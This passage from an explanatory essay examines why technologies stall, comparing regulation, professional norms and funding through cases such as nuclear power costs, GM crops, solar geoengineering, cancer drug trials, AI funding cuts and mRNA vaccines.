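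Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase in the cost of one common nuclear plant design between 1976 and 1987, according to a comparison of 61 cost accounts. A 1988 explanation from the federal database behind these figures cited both regulation and management: a proliferation of safety rules, designers' reactions to them, constant redesign, too little time between engineering and construction, and low morale.

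Regulation and poor management are hard to separate in accounts like these, so the researchers built a more detailed model of one component, the containment building. This airtight steel and concrete shell, which keeps radioactive material in if there is an accident, more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017. The researchers attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspections interfering with work on site, the cause most directly tied to regulation.

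That 30% is probably closer to a minimum than a best estimate, because Eash-Gates and colleagues count some responses to new NRC standards, such as quality-assurance programmes, partly as research and development. They count low morale separately, as worsening performance, though they accept that safety rules may have contributed to it indirectly. On the other hand, the containment building is only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost, and the period studied begins after much of the American rise. If 30% did apply to the whole ninefold rise, costs would still have risen more than sixfold without that share.

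The evidence from labour productivity is mixed. The amount of steel and concrete that nuclear workers installed per hour fell five to six times faster than in American construction generally. The sharpest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident, when the NRC was tightening its requirements. However, interviews with workers suggested that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because bad planning left them without tools and materials or put several crews in the same space.

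Builders facing the same regulator also got very different results. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary of the study that Koomey and colleagues attacked, cites St. Lucie-2 in Florida, which was under construction at the time of the accident. Its builders still finished it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt, while Pielke reports that costs for plants completed after the accident rose to nearly $11,000. Strict rules may have made reactor projects much more vulnerable to bad management, which would make both explanations partly right.

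Demand also mattered, because a utility that no longer needs a plant's electricity will cancel the plant whatever the rules are. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. They agree that the accident raised costs through new regulations, but they also blame competition from other energy sources and unpredictable growth in electricity demand.

### France, South Korea and China

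Safety regulation did not make reactors unaffordable in every country that had it. Costs rose far less in France, where builders completed each standard 900-megawatt reactor in 65 to 90 months. Pielke reports that costs rose only modestly within that series. The larger increases came when France moved to more complex designs.

In South Korea, costs fell throughout. One company, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, designs, builds, owns and runs all the country's reactors, and it began by importing large foreign models instead of developing its own. China is a more recent example. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese construction costs halved by the early 2000s and have been roughly stable since. Chinese reactors typically take five or six years to build.

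The South Korean costs come from the utility itself, and Koomey and colleagues object that nobody independent has audited them. They also calculate that the French figures omit €33 billion, mostly interest, from a true total of €106 billion. These objections make the French and Korean records less impressive, but the French omissions are much too small to close the gap with the United States.

France, South Korea and China all regulate reactor safety, so the existence of safety rules does not explain the American stall. Liu and colleagues credit China's success to stable rules, cheap state-backed finance and domestic suppliers, some of whose parts cost half as much as imports. A narrower version of the regulatory explanation still holds: rules that keep changing are very expensive when dozens of utilities each order their own version of a plant. The comparison can't show how well American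 utilities would have done under stable rules, because the successful countries also had a single builder or a government determined to build.

### Genetically modified crops

Genetically modified (GM) crops allow a cleaner comparison between countries, because a seed that works in Iowa can be planted in France without a decade of construction. American farmers began growing GM soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996, and within two decades more than 90% of both crops were GM. Argentina approved GM soybeans in the same year. Brazil's courts delayed approval, but many Brazilian farmers planted seed smuggled from Argentina, and the government eventually legalised it.

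The European Union took a different course. A company needs an EU-wide authorisation to sell a GM seed there. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, and then representatives of the member states vote, often without reaching the required majority for or against. Since 2015, member states have also been able to ban cultivation of an EU-approved crop on their own territory. European farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize authorised in 1998, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal.

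The science can't explain this difference, and neither can a general lack of interest among farmers, since Spanish farmers adopted the one crop they were allowed to plant. Public opinion is harder to rule out. European supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products in the late 1990s because shoppers didn't want them, so some crops might have failed even with quick approval. But European livestock farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soy, and the EU authorises such imports much more readily than cultivation. The rules probably prevented a good deal of planting, mostly of feed crops. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists GM crops only as a plausible case of restraint that its researchers have not investigated.

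Newer gene-editing methods can make small changes to a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. Argentina decided in 2015 that such plants could be exempt from its GM rules, but in 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants fall under the EU's GM law. The European Commission proposed looser rules in 2023, and negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a provisional agreement in December 2025. The agreement would treat gene-edited plants much like conventional ones if breeders could have produced the same changes by ordinary methods, and keep the GM rules for the rest. Because the new rules take effect two years after they enter into force, European farmers can't benefit from them before 2028, about ten years after the court's ruling.

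### Why regulators tend to refuse

Regulators may block useful technologies because of how others judge their mistakes. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes how people blame regulators for approving something that goes badly but give them little credit when it goes well, and hardly anyone holds them responsible for useful things they failed to approve.

Suppose a new nuclear plant has expected benefits of $10 billion and expected harms of $1 billion. Society should want it, but a regulator who gets credit for 1% of the benefits and blame for 20% of the harms is weighing $0.1 billion against $0.2 billion. Even a sensible regulator with nothing against nuclear power will then refuse it.

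The two mistakes also differ in how visible their victims are. Journalists can interview people who had to leave their homes after a nuclear accident, but nobody can identify which Germans died because a coal plant replaced a reactor. Drug regulators face a similar imbalance, which may help explain Scannell's "cautious regulator".

This account is plausible, but most of the evidence for it is the behaviour it is meant to explain. Heninger is unsure whether the NRC's incentives caused the American cost increases or whether opponents of nuclear power deliberately pushed for rules to slow it down. Settling this would require knowing the motives of individual officials in the 1960s and 1970s. French and South Korean regulators would also get the blame for an accident, so the asymmetry alone can't explain why their industries kept building. A likely difference is that their governments badly wanted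 the electricity. France announced its main nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate.

The US government tried to change these incentives in May 2025, when an executive order directed the NRC to set clearer limits on when it can require design changes during construction. Pielke warns that a later administration could reverse this unless Congress puts the limits into law. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) oppose the loosening itself, arguing in *Fission for Algorithms* that the United States is undermining nuclear regulation to supply AI companies with power. Even excessive caution can prevent accidents, so evidence that rules slowed a technology doesn't show that the rules were a mistake.

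### From blocked deployment to slower development

Nuclear power and GM crops mainly show how regulation affects deployment. Rules kept working products out of use in some countries, sometimes for decades. Whether the rules also slowed the development of better products depends on how developers improve these technologies.

AI Impacts argues that restrictions on nuclear plants slowed development. With fewer plants and small-scale experiments, engineers learned less about how to build reactors cheaply and safely, and the lack of progress made reactors harder to sell. This effect should be strongest when developers learn mainly by building and selling the product. Restrictions would slow a company much less if it could improve its product in a laboratory and fund the work from other income.

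Other countries can also continue the work. China based its own reactor designs on French technology while Western construction had nearly stopped. Seed companies developed new GM crops for farmers in the Americas, and in 2012 the German company BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to North Carolina. European rules seem to have moved this research abroad more than they stopped it, although research on crops that only European farmers would have wanted probably suffered.

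Restrictions on embryonic stem cell research are a more direct test because they applied to development itself. These cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them meant destroying human embryos. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines. Only 21 were eligible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*, and scientists doubted their quality. Researchers could still create and study new lines with private or state money.

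Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much American research this policy prevented. They counted how often later papers cited the main stem cell papers published before the policy, as a measure of how much research built on them. Because citations might have changed even without the policy, they compared these papers with the main papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Scientists had discovered RNA interference at about the same time, and the policy did not affect it.

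The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in the other. Suppose American citations to the RNA interference papers doubled while those to the stem cell papers rose by 20%. If both sets of citations would otherwise have grown at the same rate, American stem cell research would be 40% below its expected level. Furman and colleagues also compared American researchers with those abroad, to allow for worldwide changes in either field.

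They found a shortfall of 35 to 40%, mostly between 2001 and 2003. American research then recovered between 2004 and 2007, led by researchers at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners. Research at less prestigious universities recovered less, presumably because scientists there had fewer other sources of money. The method can miss entirely new lines of research that don't cite the original papers.

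*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted publications instead and found no significant overall effect up to 2010. American scientists contributed to 34% of embryonic stem cell papers, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two results are compatible. Only 42 of the 1,847 embryonic stem cell papers identified up to 2010 appeared in the first five years after the original discovery, so even a large early shortfall would barely affect the total. States had also begun to replace the missing federal money, providing $250 million in 2007.

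Countries with legal or cultural constraints on the research itself, such as Germany, Italy and Japan, together produced only 11% of papers on embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of other stem cell papers from the same period. Some of that gap may reflect scientists' own objections to the work. Countries with flexible policies produced 54% of the embryonic papers and 43% of the others, and American scientists collaborated unusually often with scientists there. The constraints reduced research in the countries that adopted them, but much of that research seems to have gone ahead elsewhere.

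## The view that ethics and professional norms cause stalls

Scientists' own objections can hold back a technology even where the law allows it. The usual example is solar geoengineering, cooling the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. The most studied method is to release fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. No binding treaty forbids solar geoengineering, and the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on it and adopted neither, according to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026). Yet for about forty years hardly anyone published research on it, and nobody has tried it on a scale that could cool the planet.

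AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. These are examples of technological restraint, a decision to delay, limit or give up a technology that its makers had reason to pursue. Geoengineering is a better example of restraint than of a stall, because there was never a widely accepted forecast of its arrival.

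### How norms stop research without a law

When a technology is new, often only a small group of scientists in one field can judge it. They review one another's papers and grant applications and advise the agencies that pay for research. If most of them consider a subject disreputable, a young researcher who takes it up risks going without publications, funding or a permanent job, even though nobody has forbidden the research.

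AI Impacts argues that scientists have especially strong influence at this stage because policymakers and the public defer to what they take to be the official scientific view. Scientific communities also cross borders, so their norms can reach countries that would never agree on a common law. But the communities are small, and one prestigious member can change what the rest consider acceptable.

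Opposition can also sustain itself. People object to experiments because nobody has shown that the technology is safe, and without experiments nobody can show it.

Public attitudes often stem from a warning shot, a harmful incident that changes how the public or officials see a technology. The Fukushima disaster was one for nuclear power. In medicine, the best-known is the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers watched syphilis progress in hundreds of Black men between 1932 and 1972 without treating them. The scandal led Congress to pass a 1974 law requiring ethics committees to review federally funded research on people. Opponents of studies that deliberately infect volunteers still cite Tuskegee, although its researchers infected nobody and the men, unlike such volunteers, never gave informed consent.

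AI Impacts is unsure how much effect such incidents have. They may have changed the course of a technology, or people who would have objected anyway may simply find them useful in an argument, or both.

### The taboo on solar geoengineering

AI Impacts estimates that stratospheric particles would cost $1–10 billion a year to deploy and would prevent climate damage worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Indirect costs, such as lower output from solar panels and possibly slower crop growth, might reach $100 billion. Even then, the benefits would be roughly 9 to 100 times the total costs.

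These figures assume that the cooling would work about as well as hoped. Climate models consistently show that it could begin within months, but Lazard points out that their rainfall projections differ, in some regions even on whether rainfall would increase or decrease. The particles would mask warming without removing carbon dioxide, so temperatures could climb rapidly if a war or political crisis stopped the flights, a risk known as "termination shock".

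The first papers on sunlight reflection appeared in the 1960s, according to *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026), but until 2006 researchers published only one or two a year. Many feared that a cheap technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026) reports that a climate scientist still raised this concern in 2026. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an essay arguing that scientists should study sunlight reflection. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

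That jump in the number of papers is the best evidence that a norm had been suppressing the research, because the law had not changed and the technology had not become easier. Public concern about climate change was growing in the same years and would probably have raised the number anyway, but hardly by a factor of 25 or more.

Outdoor experiments stayed off limits for longer. Harvard researchers planned one called SCoPEx, which would eventually have released small amounts of material from a balloon to see how the particles behaved. They chose Sweden for a first flight in 2021, which was meant only to test equipment and would have released nothing. According to Scientific American, environmental and Indigenous groups objected to the risks and to the lack of consultation. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024. Katharine Ricke, a geoengineering researcher quoted in Undark's *Geoengineering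 Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), says people worry less about such experiments than about what they will lead to.

The missing research is cheap compared with the possible benefits. The *SAI Research Roadmap*, published by Reflective, a nonprofit that funds work on the subject, sets out three phases of study before any deliberate cooling. Together they would cost between about $370 million and $1.4 billion, and would take 10 to 22 years if done one after another. If scientists had started in 2006 and met no opposition, they might have finished at any time between 2016 and 2028. On these estimates, the objections of the past twenty years may have delayed the technology by a decade, or by very little. The field probably lost more time in the four decades before Crutzen's essay.

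### Geoengineering in 2026

The norm is now much weaker. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberately intervening in the climate. Only a few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of such research, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

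The British government has become the world's largest funder of solar geoengineering research, according to the information site SRM360. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £56.8 million programme, described in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, that includes five outdoor experiments. The first began in January 2026 in northern Canada, where researchers pump seawater onto Arctic ice to thicken it. None of the five will release particles into the stratosphere. The one that comes closest will carry milligrams of mineral dust up in a container and bring all of it back. Each team must first consult local people and publish an independent assessment of the risks, so the researchers' standards have moved from avoiding the subject to studying it with consent.

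Private investors are funding the field too. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up founded in 2023, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles, about as much as the whole British programme. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) reports that the company wants governments as customers. Stardust seems anxious not to look reckless. E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology* reports that the company planned to draw stratospheric air into a modified aircraft and test the particles inside. In April 2026, Stardust published its own safety principles, in a field with few official rules.

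Make Sunsets, a small American company, has been less cautious. It launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* reports that when US regulators demanded information, the company disclosed total releases of about 0.1 tons. Mount Pinatubo's 1991 eruption released roughly 15 million tons. The launches had no measurable effect on the climate and are not known to have harmed anyone, but DW reports that they led Mexico to ban solar geoengineering over its territory. Many researchers also oppose the company because they think it discredits more responsible work. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that the company had 13 months of cash left by December 2026.

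### Human challenge trials for Covid vaccines

To test whether a vaccine works, a company normally gives tens of thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and waits for some of them to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers instead, so they may need only 100 to 200 people and a few weeks. In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed replacing the last phase of Covid vaccine testing with such trials, which they thought could save many months (*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*).

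The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials would have brought the licensing of Covid-19 vaccines forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. The higher number of life-years is exactly eight times the lower, so the range appears to reflect only uncertainty about the time saved. The upper end is hard to believe, because the first American authorisation came in December 2020, and eight months earlier Moderna had been testing its vaccine in people for only about a month.

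The risk to volunteers was fairly small. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) cites early Chinese data suggesting that 0.03% of infected young people died. At that rate, a trial infecting 200 volunteers would have had about a 6% chance of killing one of them. British researchers later estimated the risk for carefully chosen volunteers at 1 in 250,000, which reduces the chance to less than 0.1%. The long-term effects were much less certain.

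Rosenheck describes why each institution declined or went ahead:

- **Pfizer and Moderna** told Congress in July 2020 that they had no intention of running challenge trials. Their conventional trials were about to start.
- **Johnson & Johnson** was further behind and feared that too little virus would be circulating by the time it began testing. It paid for the production of a strain to infect volunteers with, but infections surged, its conventional trial went quickly, and it never used the strain.
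- **The US National Institutes of Health (NIH)** also paid for a strain, but Anthony Fauci, who ran its infectious disease institute, called challenge trials a "Plan C or D". NIH officials argued that the trials would take too long to set up, that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and that conventional trials would produce better data.
- **The British government** spent £33.6 million and infected its first volunteers in early 2021, after regulators had already authorised several vaccines. Its researchers wanted to study the disease as well as test vaccines, and their commercial partner, hVIVO, expected to make money.

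Rosenheck concludes that efficient conventional trials, more than ethics, made challenge trials unnecessary. *pandemic clinical trials* adds that in October 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration told companies to collect two months of safety data on half their participants. Proving sooner that a vaccine worked would therefore not have been enough to get it approved sooner.

Ethical caution could still have delayed the start of preparations. In early March 2020, an NIH researcher suggested preparing for challenge trials, but the agency did not ask him to write a plan until July. Estimates of the preparation time ranged from a few months to more than a year. Under the most optimistic estimate, a trial might have been ready by the summer if preparations had started promptly, but under the others it would have been too late anyway.

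### The recombinant DNA pause and Asilomar

Molecular biologists also restrained themselves in the 1970s, but only briefly. They had just learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer.

In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would have put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done much to invent the technique used in these experiments, both signed. Almost all scientists seem to have complied, although no law required them to.

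In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the likely danger. For riskier experiments, this meant sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the NIH turned these principles into guidelines for the research it funded. It began to relax them within three years because the feared accidents had not happened.

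The full pause had lasted about seven months. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and two years later its scientists and their partners made human insulin in bacteria. American regulators approved the product in 1982. The guidelines did slow some researchers. A rival group at Harvard worked with human DNA, which required stricter containment than Genentech's synthetic DNA, so it had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England.

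Berg and his colleagues objected to a danger they could measure and contain, and they wanted to do the experiments themselves. The organisers of Asilomar deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda. Many opponents of geoengineering object that its success might weaken the case for cutting emissions. Containment can't address that objection, which may be why the geoengineering norm lasted so much longer.

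### Norms without law, and norms without profit

Geoengineering is the only one of these three cases in which norms held back a technology for decades with little legal backing. The recombinant DNA pause was just as voluntary, but it was short. Ethics committees and drug regulators had the legal power to enforce the norm on challenge trials, and companies also had a conventional alternative that worked.

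Even for geoengineering, hardly anyone stood to profit. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain a net $10 billion or so a year, a small part of the global total. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies earned $10–25 billion a year and could perhaps have paid for geoengineering, but they would have risked a public backlash for a marginal gain. AI Impacts is uncertain who could have captured the value, and considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation.

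Governments may also have had practical reasons to wait. The damage from climate change is still small compared with what forecasters expect later in the century, and Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far had only marginal effects on human societies. International rivalry is another obstacle. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 experts and campaigners played governments and other parties. In all three, they failed to agree on how to govern stratospheric particles, and they focused more on sovereignty and strategic competition than on the climate. However, a large country could act without an agreement, and none has done so.

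Norms have been much weaker where a government sees a large advantage and can act in secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its secret programme to develop them.

Stardust may provide a better test. It has raised money despite scientists' disapproval, but it can earn that money back only if governments hire it, and governments usually take advice from scientists. If a government hires the company while most climate scientists remain opposed, that would suggest that the norm lasted so long mainly because breaking it was not profitable.

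## The view that money decides

A technology can also stall because nobody expects to earn enough by developing it, even if no one objects to it. People who hold this view often contrast computer chips with drugs. In the early 1960s the US military and NASA bought most of the integrated circuits that American firms made, to guide missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. Makers of calculators, personal computers and phones later became the main customers. Each generation of chips was good enough to sell, and the sales paid for the next one. A drug company cannot sell a drug until regulators approve it, however close the drug is to working.

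Suppose a technology takes four stages to develop. Each stage lasts three years and costs $1 billion, paid at the start, and investors want a return of 10% a year. If every stage ends in a product that sells, each product needs to bring in $1.33 billion, which can pay for the next stage. If only the last product sells, it has to bring in $8.6 billion, even if everyone knows in advance that it will work.

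*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by Matthijs Maas, lists many technologies that governments or companies delayed or gave up, including nuclear-powered aircraft and French hovertrains. Maas thinks a technology was easier to give up if the path to it was long, the payoff was uncertain and there were no profitable uses along the way.

Investors also care about value capture, the share of a technology's benefit that goes to those who pay to develop it. No company would run a large trial of whether a certain exercise routine prevents heart disease, because once people knew the result they could exercise for free. Patents help only partly. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) cites estimates that drug companies capture between 2 and 20% of what their drugs are worth to society.

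### Cancer drugs and the patent clock

Budish and colleagues looked for research that companies had skipped because it would take too long to pay off. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies almost always file before human trials begin, because a rival might otherwise patent the compound first. Each year of trials therefore uses up a year of protection.

If a company and society discount the future at the same rate, the patent covers this share of a drug's useful life, in discounted terms:

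1 − δ^(20−t)

Here t is the number of years between filing and approval. The weight δ is what a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit this year, allowing for interest and the chance that a better drug appears.

Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how much t can vary. One tested a treatment for cancer that had spread, followed patients for a median of about 13 months, and took 3 years in all. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, followed patients for a median of 9 years, and took 18 years in all. If δ is 0.95 and the companies filed for patents just before the trials, a patent would cover 58% of the first treatment's useful life and 10% of the second's. A company paid for the first trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the second.

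American law reduces this effect. Since 1984, some companies have been able to recover half a year of patent life for each year of trials, up to five years. But managers may also be more impatient than society, which would discourage long projects even if patents never expired. Budish and colleagues could not tell whether patent expiry or impatience mattered more.

One study compared the number of cancer trials registered between 1973 and 2011 with how long patients survived. Trials usually have to show that a drug extends life, so they take longer when patients live longer.

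| Patients | Five-year survival | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned | Poor | 17,700 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,900 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,400 |
| Cancer has not spread | About 70% | 6,100 |
| No cancer yet (prevention) | – | About 500 |

Adjusting for the years of life lost to each stage of cancer barely changed the pattern. But early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, in which case companies would be right to leave them alone.

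Budish and colleagues used blood cancers to test this. For leukaemias and lymphomas, regulators accept surrogate endpoints, early measurements such as blood cell counts that stand in for survival. Trials can then be short even if patients live for many years. Among these cancers, the researchers found no tendency for trials to become rarer as survival improved. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers. The extra trials were for patients with longer survival, where a surrogate saves the most time. Where patients died quickly, blood cancers had no more trials than other cancers, which suggests that blood cancers are not just easier to study in general.

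This is strong evidence that waiting time affects investment, but it doesn't fully separate money from science. Doctors can sample blood easily, which makes a quick endpoint possible but also helps researchers see what a drug is doing. If Scannell is right about predictive validity, we would also expect more research in these diseases for scientific reasons.

Long waits also discourage public funders. Cancers with five-year survival 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer publicly funded trials and 13% fewer privately funded ones. Only the gap between those figures suggests a problem specific to companies, though the registry did not record the sponsor of about half the trials. The evidence from prevention is more consistent, since all six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

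To estimate how many years of life were lost, Budish and colleagues asked what would have happened if survival for other cancers had improved as it did for blood cancers. Five-year survival would have been 13 percentage points higher on average, or about one extra year of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, that comes to 890,000 life-years. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70,000 to 1.7 million. It also depends on equally good surrogates existing for other cancers, which nobody has shown.

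Cancer research does not lack money overall. *Comparison of Sales Income and Research and Development Costs*, a study of what cancer drugs earn, cites a count of 4,006 randomised cancer trials in 2017, about half of all drug trials. Companies spend heavily, but on the patients who can give them an answer soonest. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* disputes that companies favour these patients, because they sponsor many trials in breast and prostate cancer, where survival is good. But those cancers are also very common, and Budish and colleagues allowed for the number of patients.

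Poor value capture also discourages companies from developing good surrogate endpoints. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, showed that high blood pressure and cholesterol lead to heart disease. Regulators then accepted both as endpoints, and companies used them to win approval for statins and most other modern heart drugs. No single company would have paid for the study, since its rivals would have benefited just as much. The same problem may help explain why researchers spent twelve years trying to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials.

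### The Lighthill report

Computing as a whole has paid for its own development, but AI research depended on grants for most of its history, and funders twice withdrew much of their support.

Britain's Science Research Council helped set up AI research at Edinburgh in the 1960s. By the early 1970s it was worried that British researchers were not delivering what they had promised, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). The council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review the field. The American AI pioneer John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, notes that the council wanted help deciding which funding requests to support, and that Lighthill claimed no previous knowledge of the subject.

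Lighthill's 1973 report was harshest about work meant to link practical automation with the study of the brain, including building robots. He also criticised programs that proved mathematical theorems, because the number of possible steps in a proof grows so fast that it soon cancels out the advantage of a faster computer. British AI research slowed dramatically, and many writers have blamed the report.

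Poor results were part of the reason, since Lighthill had real failures to point to. But Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start. Lighthill had also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he was unlikely to favour a field with few applications. Local politics probably contributed too. Edinburgh's AI researchers were feuding with one another, and the overview to an archived copy of the *Lighthill 1973 Report* mentions pressure from Edinburgh to buy the American computer that most US researchers used.

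In 1973 Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with the conclusions of Lighthill's report, but in 1982 he co-wrote a review that recommended a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh. Lighthill insisted that his report had helped AI there by forcing a reorganisation.

### Expert systems and Strategic Computing

By 1982 AI had a commercial product, the expert system, a program that applied rules collected from human specialists. One such program, XCON, worked out how to configure computers for customers of the Digital Equipment Corporation, which estimated that XCON saved $40 million a year. Start-ups multiplied, and in 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme called Strategic Computing to build intelligent machines. The programme spent $1 billion in ten years. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, attribute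 the launch partly to technical optimism, but also to President Reagan's defence build-up and to alarm about a Japanese computing programme.

Expert systems were slow to build. An early one for medical diagnosis had taken 20 person-years to produce 475 rules, and developers had to start again for each new subject. DARPA therefore paid two Californian start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to create general-purpose software into which anyone could load the rules for their own field. Neither succeeded. Teknowledge's version was late and lacked much of what the company had promised, and both firms went back to building custom systems for clients. Meanwhile, ordinary workstations became powerful enough to replace the specialised computers that ran much AI software, and the market for these specialised machines collapsed.

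In 1987 Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office. He thought AI lacked the basic ideas it needed and compared pursuing it to rowing to the moon. Spending on AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed him three years of progress in speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, he replied that he "didn't see any new ideas".

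Schwartz made these cuts mostly in response to results. He cut funding for expert systems, which had disappointed, but increased it for speech recognition, which was improving. He also began to fund neural networks, the approach behind today's AI models. He favoured computers with many processors working in parallel, the programme's clearest success. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the programme's goals were premature.

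Other cuts had nothing to do with results. The parallel-computer project got $24 million in 1986 instead of the hoped-for $40 million, because Congress had passed a law to force down the federal deficit and Reagan had shielded his missile defence programme from the resulting spending cuts. The project's budget then stayed flat just as its first machines were succeeding. The project still kept producing faster computers, so a moderate loss of funding did not stop a technology that was working well.

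AI's two funding collapses fit the idea that technologies advance when each step makes money. Chip makers had customers throughout, while AI researchers had to persuade a few officials that a distant goal was worth the cost. XCON was profitable, but the profits did not lead to a more general system.

### Messenger RNA vaccines

Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that make proteins. An mRNA vaccine contains instructions for a piece of a virus. The patient's cells make that piece, and the immune system learns to recognise it. Researchers first got mice to make proteins from injected mRNA in 1990, but few funders were interested. Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, repeatedly failed to win grants, and the university demoted her in 1995. Ten years later she and Drew Weissman showed that altering one of mRNA's building blocks greatly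 reduced the inflammation the mRNA caused. They won a Nobel Prize for this in 2023.

Funding grew in the 2010s. DARPA awarded Moderna up to $25 million in 2013, and the company raised about $600 million on the stock market in 2018. Still, no regulator had approved an mRNA product when Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020. Britain authorised an mRNA vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech less than eleven months later, whereas new vaccines had typically taken about ten years.

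The US government committed about $2.5 billion to developing Moderna's vaccine and buying the first 100 million doses. This let the company prepare each phase of testing before the last had finished, and make doses before it knew whether they worked. Pfizer took no American development money, though it had a $1.95 billion order that depended on authorisation. Its partner, BioNTech, had German support. Pfizer announced its results a week before Moderna. A rich company with a guaranteed buyer could evidently move as fast as one the government paid in advance.

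Regulators saved time by reviewing data as they arrived and letting trial phases overlap. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised Pfizer's vaccine three weeks after the company applied, whereas an ordinary review takes about ten months. Widespread infection also sped up the trials.

None of this would have worked so quickly without earlier science. Moderna settled on its design within days of seeing the sequence because researchers studying a related virus, MERS, had already learned how to hold the key protein in the right shape. Others had developed the fatty particles that carry mRNA into cells. The German company CureVac also had government investment and a large European order, but it used mRNA without Karikó and Weissman's alteration. Its vaccine was only 48% effective, compared with about 95% for the other two, although a low dose and new variants may also have contributed to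 the difference.

At a rough guess, fast review saved six to nine months, and overlapping the trial phases saved another year or more. Money and regulators both helped make that overlap possible. The earlier science probably saved more time than both combined. Decades of well-funded research had failed to produce an HIV vaccine, so money and urgency were not enough on their own.

Older evidence on purchase guarantees supports the same conclusion. *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines*, a critique of a proposal to promise large purchases in advance, cites research by the economist Amy Finkelstein. She found that large firms respond to a bigger market by testing vaccines they have already discovered but set aside. For each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue, companies spend about 6 cents more a year on research and development. A guarantee in 1995 might therefore have done little for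 mRNA vaccines, while steady grants to researchers like Karikó might have helped a lot.

### Whether money leads or follows

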